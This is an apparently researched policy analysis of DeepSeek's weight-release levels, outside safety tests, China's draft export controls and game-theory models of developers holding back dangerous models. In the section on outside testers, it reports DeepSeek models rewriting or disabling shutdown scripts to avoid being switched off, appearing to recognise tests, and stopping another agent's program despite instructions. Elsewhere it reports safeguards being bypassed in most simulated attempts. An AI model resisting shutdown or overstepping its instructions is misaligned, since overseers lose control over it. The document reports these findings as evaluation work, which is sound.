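On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul pledge, published rules for releasing its own weights. If a future model matches the best in the world in a dangerous skill, DeepSeek will keep the weights private unless it can document that the remaining risk is safely below its limit. Other non-signatories have announced less. Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly released models with weaker hacking skills, and Tencent asked outside firms to review one of its models. The Chinese government has proposed export controls that would cover every developer in the country, signatory or not.

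### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's twelve-page document summarizes its policy on systemic risks, the company's term for severe harm from the most capable models. The most detailed account is 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, written for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. DeepSeek examines four dangers: cyberattack, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. For each, it asks what the model can do, whether the model tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

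DeepSeek then gives the model a level in each area by comparing it with a group of open-weight models and a group of frontier models. Overall benchmark rankings do not decide the level, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that trails the leaders overall can therefore still face the strictest rules because of one skill.

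| Level | How the model compares in that risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | DeepSeek may publish after its ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the frontier group | Red-line analysis; strict mitigations, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without guardrails; explicit approval from the ethics committee. DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
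| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier group | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin; otherwise DeepSeek may not publish |

A red line is the limit beyond which DeepSeek considers a risk unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that limit and the risk left after mitigation.

The ethics committee oversees the whole policy and approves L2 releases. It has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. These groups are all internal, so nobody on the committee, as 程 describes it, represents a regulator or the public.

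DeepSeek assesses the release of a model's weights separately from offering the model through its own website and API. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, pointed out that approval to offer a model as a service does not authorise DeepSeek to publish the weights. DeepSeek wrote that the question is usually through which channel and on what terms to release a model, and rarely whether to release it.

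DeepSeek commits not to go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It could then postpone the release, substitute another version or restrict some of the model's abilities, according to a news item from Inc. Russia, a business publication. DeepSeek nonetheless reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, arguing that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model and allow users to keep data on their own machines. It had not withdrawn any model from open release when it published the policy.

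### A model with different levels

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model and scores it from 0 to 100 on dangerous skills in each area. The numbers here are invented.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Weakest score that counts as frontier | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 45 | 70 | 72 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 60 | 75 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 65 | 40 | L1 |
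| Loss of control | 50 | 60 | 52 | L2 |

DeepSeek could publish the weights if biology were the only concern. But the same weights contain all of the model's skills, so DeepSeek can't release its biology skills without its hacking skills, and the cyber result determines whether it can publish.

DeepSeek would have to estimate the cyber risk that remains after mitigation and compare it with its red line. If the red line were a 30 per cent chance that an amateur using the model breaks into a well-defended company, and DeepSeek estimated the chance at 12 per cent, it could record a margin of 18 points. It could then release the model, provided the model also met the L2 conditions for loss of control. An estimate of 28 per cent would leave a margin of two points, less than the likely error in any such estimate. 程 named quantifying the margin as one of the hard problems the company still faces.

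DeepSeek could also keep the weights private and sell access to the model, if the filters on its own service lowered the risk enough. Or it could weaken the model's cyber skills until it scored 40, which would make it L1 in that area. But if a user's retraining raised the score back to 72, attackers would have the L3 model anyway.

### Problems with the levels

The reference points move whenever another developer releases a stronger model. In the example, if a competitor released an open-weight model with a cyber score of 75, DeepSeek's model, still at 72, would fall below the strongest open-weight model and drop from L3 to L1. DeepSeek could get the same result by waiting a few months. Meta and OpenAI partly avoid this problem by measuring certain thresholds against a fixed baseline.

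DeepSeek can reply that a weaker model adds little risk once attackers can download a better one. It also promises to record each model's marginal and cumulative contributions to a risk, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of the harm. Few of the signatories' frameworks address accumulation so directly. DeepSeek's records would show a series of small increases, but the levels themselves do not limit the total.

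Another weakness is that DeepSeek's framework, as described in 程 and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, requires the red-line analysis only for L2 and L3 models. If the best open-weight model already exceeds DeepSeek's red line for biological weapons, a slightly weaker model is L1 and skips the analysis, even if it also exceeds the red line. The general promise not to release a model with unacceptable remaining risk might still stop the release, but DeepSeek would have to find the problem without the procedure designed for that.

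The accounts also differ on what DeepSeek compares. According to 程, the test is whether a model's risk is below the reference model's, while IT之家 says the test is whether its capability is lower. Comparing capability is safer for published weights, because a model's refusals could lower its measured risk, but users can remove those refusals.

Testing without guardrails is better than testing the finished product. But TechNode and Exame describe a test that switches off the protections in the service, which is less demanding than the retraining tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss and that Meta has promised. The policy would be much stronger if DeepSeek ran retraining tests too.

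Outsiders can't check DeepSeek's red lines or margins. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgment and the emerging international discussion, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), an article on a Bulgarian news site. The company records the margin internally, so the public could not tell a large margin from one that the committee stretched to fit a planned launch.

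DeepSeek has promised more openness about its decisions than about its limits. It has promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, confirming that it evaluated the model under the policy. The card will name the risk areas, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for the release. If DeepSeek's next cards contain these results and reasons, which Zhipu's card for GLM-5.3 lacked, researchers will be able to criticise its reasoning and, after a few releases, see any pattern of weak reasons.

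### What outside testers found

A week before it published the policy, DeepSeek had received one outside assessment. It paid Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that helped write China's voluntary risk management framework in 2025, to test the August version of its V4 Pro model. The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026).

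Concordia tested the model with and without added guardrails in five areas, counting biological and chemical risks separately. It compared the results with those of the April version of V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and the best closed models in every area. It could help a user find and exploit security flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and could help with tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

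The safeguards had improved since April but were still weak against determined users. When Concordia adapted its attacks to get around them, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

In the most widely reported result, the model without guardrails rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off, compared with 12 per cent with guardrails. Concordia warned that the model often appeared to recognise such tests, so these percentages may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use. dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026) also described a Fudan University study that found the same ability in several leading Chinese and Western models.

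Fangcun AI, a safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, had tested a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in October without funding or special access from DeepSeek. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, but in only 2 per cent when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. In a long task, the model also stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that such problems were common to large models, not specific to DeepSeek.

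Li also argued that open weights give outsiders more opportunity to examine a model than closed systems do. But Concordia and Fangcun both tested DeepSeek's models through an API, as they would have tested a closed model. Concordia's test without guardrails is closer to what a downloader would have, though neither group retrained a model to see what an attacker could turn it into.

Concordia found V4 Pro weaker than the best open-weight models in every area, so under the new policy DeepSeek would probably have rated it L1 throughout. It could then have published the weights without red-line analysis or the committee's explicit approval. Concordia stressed that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk once people are using a model. A model that resists shutdown in two cases out of five might deserve a closer look even if its rivals are more capable.

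The assessment also came about three months after the version it examined, so DeepSeek can use the findings only for later models.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI

Alibaba and Tencent released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber skills before DeepSeek announced its policy, according to Actualno. The article does not name the models or describe how the companies weakened them, so it is unclear from this account whether retraining could restore those skills.

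Tencent also brought in outside reviewers for Hy4, the second-highest-scoring open-weight model in Artificial Analysis' November comparison. They were Fangcun and Alice, an Israeli-American start-up, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Zhipu worked with Concordia in September, after publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. If several companies use the same few testers, their results could eventually become comparable, but none of these arrangements obliges a company to cancel a release.

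Neither article lists Moonshot AI among the companies that had weakened a model or hired outside testers. Its absence matters more than a weaker developer's would, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model overall in late November. If Kimi K3.1 Pro also leads in a particular risk area, it sets the reference below which DeepSeek can release models at L1. Moonshot's decisions could loosen DeepSeek's rules without either company intending it.

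Chinese developers have rarely published safety test results. In an October 2026 analysis cited by Actualno, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies over several years and found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent, or about 31 models. The count probably includes many small variants that nobody would expect to be dangerous, but DeepSeek's promise to publish a model card with safety results for every general-purpose release is still a considerable change.

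### Rules that would bind every Chinese developer

Chinese leaders have both supported open models and worried about them. In July, Xi Jinping called to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*). He has also said that measures to prevent loss of control need to keep pace, according to New York Times coverage cited in 聯合新聞網's *陸開源AI拓展海外市場 北京憂「數據投毒」等風險*. By September, the planning ministry had linked the sharing of open-source AI to compliance systems, and the national standards body had begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

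That month the standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Actualno reported that this version was the first to warn that the most powerful models could bypass safeguards and resist shutdown. The framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it does not automatically break the law. In November the government issued a stronger warning, that advanced models showed signs of escaping human control and could threaten humanity's survival.

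The strongest measure is a draft export rule that China's commerce and science ministries published on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure and core government work.

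A wider group of models would need a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* described these as models trained on "important data" that also have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Important data is information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, added a threshold of 10^26 computing operations and described meeting a technical threshold as enough on its own for a model to be covered. On that reading, the controls would reach many more models, including ones trained on no important data.

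Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and MiniMax's M4, with 2.74 trillion, exceed the size limit. GLM-5.3, which CAISI judged the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing, has only 753 billion. It might still need a licence because of its ranking or training compute, but size alone is a poor guide to how much harm a model could do. DeepSeek's comparison of particular skills is a better guide.

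The draft also has looser rules for open models. It would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences. The restrictions would still not apply to websites and APIs. A developer might therefore only have to complete some paperwork before publishing weights that people abroad can download. Catherine Thorbecke concluded in her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing wasn't shutting off the supply of open models but was making clear that it could.

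One part of the draft took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies before making them, an arrangement with no precedent in earlier revisions, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The duty applies, for example, when a company licenses its technology abroad or transfers ownership to a foreign buyer. An open licence that anyone abroad can accept by downloading a file looks much like licensing abroad, but ChinaTalk noted that what counts as exporting an AI model is still unclear. Consultation on the rest of the draft ran until 15 November.

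Safety is one of several reasons for the proposal. The commerce ministry cited the risk that hostile groups would use models to attack critical infrastructure, and said it wanted AI to stay under human control. It also called the revision routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). ChinaTalk observed that in recent years the list has mostly covered technologies that other countries depend on, which gives China leverage. The New York Times reported that officials also fear users will remove the political censorship built into Chinese models. Officials concerned with leverage or censorship might approve or restrict a model regardless of how dangerous it is.

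### What moved these companies

Actualno described DeepSeek's policy as a direct result of changing official attitudes in China. The timing supports this, since the policy followed the September framework, the October export proposal and the November warning. Analysts had expected a tightening for months. In July, Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, who thought that as the strongest open models approached the cyber and biological capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos, Beijing might find them too dangerous to release. A developer in DeepSeek's position could hope that a credible policy of its own would persuade regulators to leave decisions about releases to the company. None of this shows that an official asked DeepSeek to act.

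Competitors probably had some influence on DeepSeek's policy. Zhipu had delayed GLM-5.3 in August because of its cyber skills, and Tencent had already used outside reviewers. According to 程, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 1 December that they would slow down to work on alignment and the security of their weights. DeepSeek's policy came two days later, but the company is unlikely to have written twelve pages of rules and set up a committee in that time.

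DeepSeek's customers mostly give it a reason to keep publishing its weights. Inc. Russia noted that companies that need to keep data on their own machines could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot AI if DeepSeek closed its best models. Other customers would become more dependent on DeepSeek's paid service, so the company could also gain from closing those models. L3 covers models that match the world's best, and these would also earn the most behind an API. If DeepSeek withholds one, outsiders will need the reasons in its model card to tell whether it did so out of caution or because its business plan changed.

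DeepSeek's concern for its reputation abroad may explain the form of its policy. The policy uses the EU's legal term, "systemic risk", and its four risk areas closely match those that the EU's code of practice requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess. Concordia, the tester DeepSeek chose, was one of 20 organisations that the EU's AI Office selected in 2026 for a workshop on standards for outside evaluators. DeepSeek may have been preparing for European regulators, or may have borrowed the most detailed official vocabulary available.

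None of the accounts of DeepSeek's policy credits the Seoul pledge. The pledge could still have influenced the policy indirectly through the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, which DeepSeek signed in December 2024 and which Singer believes the Seoul text inspired. But those commitments contain no promise to withhold a dangerous model. DeepSeek's promise not to proceed when the remaining risk is unacceptable is much closer to what the Seoul signatories promised, although DeepSeek also decides for itself what is unacceptable.

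## What can restraint by some developers achieve if others keep releasing?

If DeepSeek closed its best models, customers and attackers could turn to Alibaba's or Moonshot AI's. A developer that holds back a dangerous model can delay public access to its capabilities, but can't prevent it while others are able and willing to publish. The length of the delay depends much more on which developers hold back than on how many do.

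### How long a delay lasts

A capability becomes public when the first developer that has it publishes the weights. A group that holds back therefore gains this much time:

delay = earliest release date among developers outside the group − earliest release date if nobody had held back

Suppose five developers, A to E, will each be able to publish a model that can break into an ordinary company's network. They will be ready at months 0, 2, 3, 5 and 12, respectively. If nobody holds back, A publishes at month 0.

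| Developers that hold back | How many | First to publish | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D and E | 4 | A, month 0 | None |
| A | 1 | B, month 2 | 2 months |
| A, C, D and E | 4 | B, month 2 | 2 months |
| A and B | 2 | C, month 3 | 3 months |
| A, B and C | 3 | D, month 5 | 5 months |
| A, B, C and D | 4 | E, month 12 | 12 months |
| All five | 5 | Nobody | No release |

Of the three groups with four members, one gains nothing, one gains two months and one gains a year. Restraint by A alone achieves more than restraint by the other four together.

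The effect of one developer's restraint also depends on what the others do. If only D holds back, it achieves nothing, because A has already published. If A, B and C also hold back, D's restraint adds seven months of delay.

The model leaves out the cost of using a capability. A developer that releases second can still add danger by making the same capability cheaper to use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far.

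The model also treats the five dates as independent, but developers learn from one another. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. If that is right, a closed developer that restricted access to its AI model, not only to the weights, would also slow its followers, and the delay would be longer than the formula gives.

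### Why members leave

A developer that holds back loses customers, while everyone benefits from the delay. Suppose D and E will never join, so A, B and C can gain at most five months of delay. Each month is worth one point to each of them, because it means fewer attacks on their customers and less pressure for harsh laws. Each developer that holds back loses four points in business.

| Developers that hold back | Delay | A's result | B's result | C's result |
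|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 5 months | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| A and B | 3 months | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 |
| A | 2 months | 2 − 4 = −2 | 2 | 2 |
| None | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three would be better off holding back together than all publishing. But if A and B hold back, C gets three points by publishing instead of one by holding back. B then does better by publishing too, and A has no reason to hold back alone, so all three end up with no points.

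Economists have studied the same problem in environmental treaties, which no world government exists to enforce. Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In his models, few countries stay in such an agreement unless full cooperation would achieve little more than they would achieve separately.

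A minimum-participation condition can help. If the agreement binds A, B and C only once all three have joined, C can no longer benefit from the others' restraint without joining. C gets one point with the agreement and none without it, so it joins. But the condition has to name the right parties, because an agreement that took effect once any three developers had joined could start with C, D and E and achieve nothing.

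The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer could enter into force only after at least eleven parties had ratified it, and those parties had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Ratification by large consumers therefore counted for more. A treaty that instead requires ratification by specific states gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs 44 named states to ratify it, and several have not, so it is still not in force, although the UN adopted it in 1996.

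A broken agreement is harder to punish with open weights than with pollution. If a country leaves an emissions treaty, the others can respond by emitting more. If C agrees to hold back and then publishes at month 3, A and B can publish too, but C's customers already have the model and C has had three months of the others' restraint. A and B can only punish C by refusing to hold back their next models. An agreement among open-weight developers therefore depends on all of them expecting many more rounds. One advantage is that nobody can publish weights in secret, although outsiders may still disagree about whether a published model was dangerous enough to break the agreement.

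The Seoul signatories attached no such condition to their promises. OpenAI's and Google's clauses about competitors resemble one, since they let a company relax when others don't cooperate. But a competitor loses little when OpenAI relaxes its safeguards, so the clauses give others little reason to join.

### What high compliance can hide

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) answered scholars who had noticed that states keep most treaty promises without much enforcement. They argued that states often sign treaties that require little more than the states would have done anyway, so high compliance might show only that a treaty was shallow. They proposed to measure an agreement's depth by how far it moves its members from what they would have done without it, and expected deeper agreements to need more enforcement.

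By this measure, Anthropic's record of never publishing weights is weak evidence of the Seoul pledge's effect, because Anthropic sold access to closed models before it signed. Most of OpenAI's restraint has the same commercial explanation. Both companies' safety frameworks are also weak evidence, since they had them before Seoul. It would be better evidence if a signatory cancelled a release it wanted to make because of its promise. Zhipu's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 comes close, but Zhipu had published no framework that required it.

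Publishing a framework was the pledge's only promise with a deadline, and eight of the twenty companies had still not done it ten months after that date. If the pledge had been merely shallow, asking only for what companies would have done anyway, nearly all of them should have kept that promise. Several companies apparently would not have produced even a document on their own. A shallow agreement can also make deeper ones easier later by giving officials and companies a common vocabulary.

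### How far open models trail closed ones

In the delay model, closed developers' reasons for withholding their weights don't matter. The capability lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, therefore measures how long withholding weights delays public access to a capability, or how much time it gives defenders.

yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives a clear definition. Take the score of a new open model, find the date on which any closed model first reached that score, and count the time between the two releases. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' general index, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag says when closed models were as good as GLM-5.2, and not how much better they had become since.

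Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the most capable open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months on its own general index. The gap in score was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of around three months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated the lag at four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

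AISI tested the cyberattack skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, at four levels from technically minded beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack simulated networks. One simulation was a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these simulations, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks and they lack active defenders.

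In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average | About 3 months |
| AISI | December 2025 | General ability | 4 to 8 months |
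| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, cited by Fasano and colleagues | September 2026 | Cyberattack, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
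| Barry | October 2026 | Cyberattack, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap depends a good deal on the test. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on one general measure and about six on another, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little. The evidence on whether the gap is closing is mixed. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in cyber skills through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. But Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four.

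AISI calls this gap preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. The time is useful only if the fixes reach users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the public code but not yet shipped them to users, so anyone could see what was broken.

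### What holding back would have gained in 2026

The signatories could not have delayed open access to the strongest general abilities by withholding their open-weight models in late 2026. The strongest open model in late November was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the non-signatory Moonshot AI, and the strongest in September was from Xiaomi, another non-signatory. Both models would have led whether or not any signatory had released open weights.

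Restraint by Moonshot AI, which did not sign the commitments, would have lowered the best score on Artificial Analysis' index more than restraint by all twenty signatories. Without Moonshot's model, the best score would have fallen from 46 to 35. If every Chinese developer had held back, it would have been 31, achieved by a model from the American start-up Thinking Machines.

Cyberattack was different because the strongest open model tested, GLM-5.3, came from Zhipu, which had signed the commitments. Fasano and colleagues found that it built complete attacks on a browser almost as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Zhipu published the weights in late August, so closed developers had kept that level of skill from the public for four to five months by not publishing theirs.

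If Zhipu had held back as well, the next open developer would have determined when an open model matched Mythos Preview, and the lags give a rough idea of that date. AISI's tests put open models four to seven months behind, with Zhipu near the fast end of that range. A developer at the slow end would have matched Mythos Preview in November, so Zhipu's restraint would have delayed a match by two to three months. A developer ten months behind, the slow end of AISI's range for 2025, would have needed until February 2027, a delay of more than five months. If Epoch AI's four-month average for general ability applied to several developers at once, others would have been about as fast as Zhipu and the delay would have been close to nothing.

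Rivals' actual releases weakly support the middle estimate. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2. Moonshot AI had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, about six weeks after Zhipu published GLM-5.2. If Zhipu had withheld GLM-5.2, it would have delayed open access to a model at least that capable by only about six weeks.

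GLM-5.3 was harder to match. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, while Zhipu reported 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, although the two figures came from different testers. The Decoder reported that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 completed an attack in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. At the end of October, two months after the release, GLM-5.3 still had the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

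The gain also depends on how the capability is defined. According to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, a Swedish news report, Kimi K3 became the first open model to complete one of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks in August, and two months later GLM-5.3 completed three. Zhipu's restraint with GLM-5.3 could have delayed an open model that completes three attacks, but not one that completes a single attack, because Moonshot AI had already published Kimi K3.

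Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which on this estimate was perhaps a fifth or a sixth of the time it could have gained by not publishing the model at all.

### Signing, staying out and holding back

The delay depends on whether a company holds back dangerous models, regardless of whether it signed the Seoul pledge.

Mistral and Zhipu received the recognition that came with signing, but neither had published the promised framework by June 2026. This free-riding makes the list of signatories misleading, because it suggests that more companies have accepted limits than really have. Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 had the same effect on the delay gained by other developers' restraint as a release by a company that had never signed.

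DeepSeek, which had not signed the commitments, released V3.2 in December 2025 with a system card that mentioned no safety tests before deployment, according to *The problem with DeepSeek* in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote it, thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous and allowed that DeepSeek might have tested it privately. He worried more that a developer that appears to skip testing strengthens the argument that American companies should cut corners too, since dangerous models will exist anyway.

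An outsider can also win customers whom careful companies turn away, such as security teams whose legitimate requests closed models refuse. But most of the outsiders' success seems to come from low prices. Chinese laboratories handled more than 45 per cent of weekly use on OpenRouter by April 2026, according to the Manhattan Institute, which thinks Chinese models win today largely on price. A company that wins customers this way is engaging in ordinary competition, not free-riding on other companies' caution.

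Late in 2026, several developers that had not signed the commitments still limited what they trained or released. Moonshot AI removed cyber-related material from the data and practice environments it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said it aimed not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Tencent filtered material on developing attacks, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of Hy4's training data, The Straits Times reported in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Alibaba went further and did not publish the full model's weights for its latest Qwen flagship, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

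These companies are not free-riding, since they give up some capability and don't get credit for belonging to the pledge. It is less clear how much capability they lose and how much safer their models become. On Moonshot AI's own cyber benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the limits. It still beat its predecessor, and nobody outside the company has verified the scores. Filtering the training data should remain effective for longer after release than training a model to refuse, but a determined user can supply some of the missing material.

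Ding and Anderson connect the limits with the draft export rule that China published on 16 October. The draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, which gives Chinese companies a strong reason to weaken a model before foreigners can download it. But the draft probably did not cause these decisions, because a company normally chooses its training data months before a release. Moonshot AI announced its new model within about a week of the proposal, and Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. The companies may have expected the rule or had reasons of their own. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach the point where they could do real harm.

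Whatever their motives, these companies delayed the date when a rival would match GLM-5.3, so a signatory's restraint would have achieved more. Restraint can also spread through DeepSeek's new levels, which compare each model with the strongest open one, according to IT之家. If Zhipu had kept GLM-5.3's weights private, a DeepSeek model with slightly weaker cyber skills than GLM-5.3 could face stricter conditions than it does now.

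### Who joined the later pledges

Governments have kept announcing voluntary commitments since Seoul, but none of these has led the strongest open-weight developers to promise to withhold dangerous models.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Indian and international developers voluntarily committed to share anonymous data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. This widened participation, and the subjects matter to countries that had little say at earlier summits. But neither promise would delay a release, so both are easy to keep in the sense that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described.

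The White House accord of 29 September 2026 had fewer signatories than the Seoul pledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described it as covering internal controls and an external auditor. The Seoul pledge required no outside inspection, so the accord goes further on this point. But it is legally unenforceable, and it added no new developers because all six companies had already signed at Seoul. Amazon, which published Ergo two months later, did not sign the accord.

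The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but so far it does not cover open-source models, according to The Next Web. Reviewing closed models first makes sense if they are the most capable, but reviewing an open model can only help before its release.

Alibaba and DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments but none of the other pledges, and the Chinese commitments contain no promise to withhold a model. Pledges with broad membership have thus required little, and only companies that had already signed something similar joined the more demanding one, much as Barrett's theory would predict.

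A government that can bind every developer in its country avoids this problem, because companies can't withdraw when a competitor does. China's draft export rule could therefore do more for the delay than another voluntary pledge. Whether Beijing wants to use it this way is uncertain. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) noted that open models had suited both the industry and the government, but that limits might now be necessary.

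Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that a US-China agreement on open weights would be easier to reach if both countries had strong open models, because each would be giving up something comparable. If the United States proposed rules while having no open model capable enough to fall under them, China could see the proposal as a pretext to hold back Chinese industry. This is a good argument about incentives, but to get that symmetry, the United States would have to encourage the publication of models powerful enough to need rules.

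### The case against holding back

So far the argument has assumed that delay is desirable. Many people who work on AI disagree, and some of them work for signatories.

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the signatories accepted that the models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models let more people find and repair flaws. They also wrote that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had all signed the Seoul pledge, which is compatible with the letter because a company can oppose a general ban and still withhold a particular model.

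Anthropic did not sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3 partly support him. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts but failed against Anthropic's protected models.

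Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in supports the defenders' argument. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

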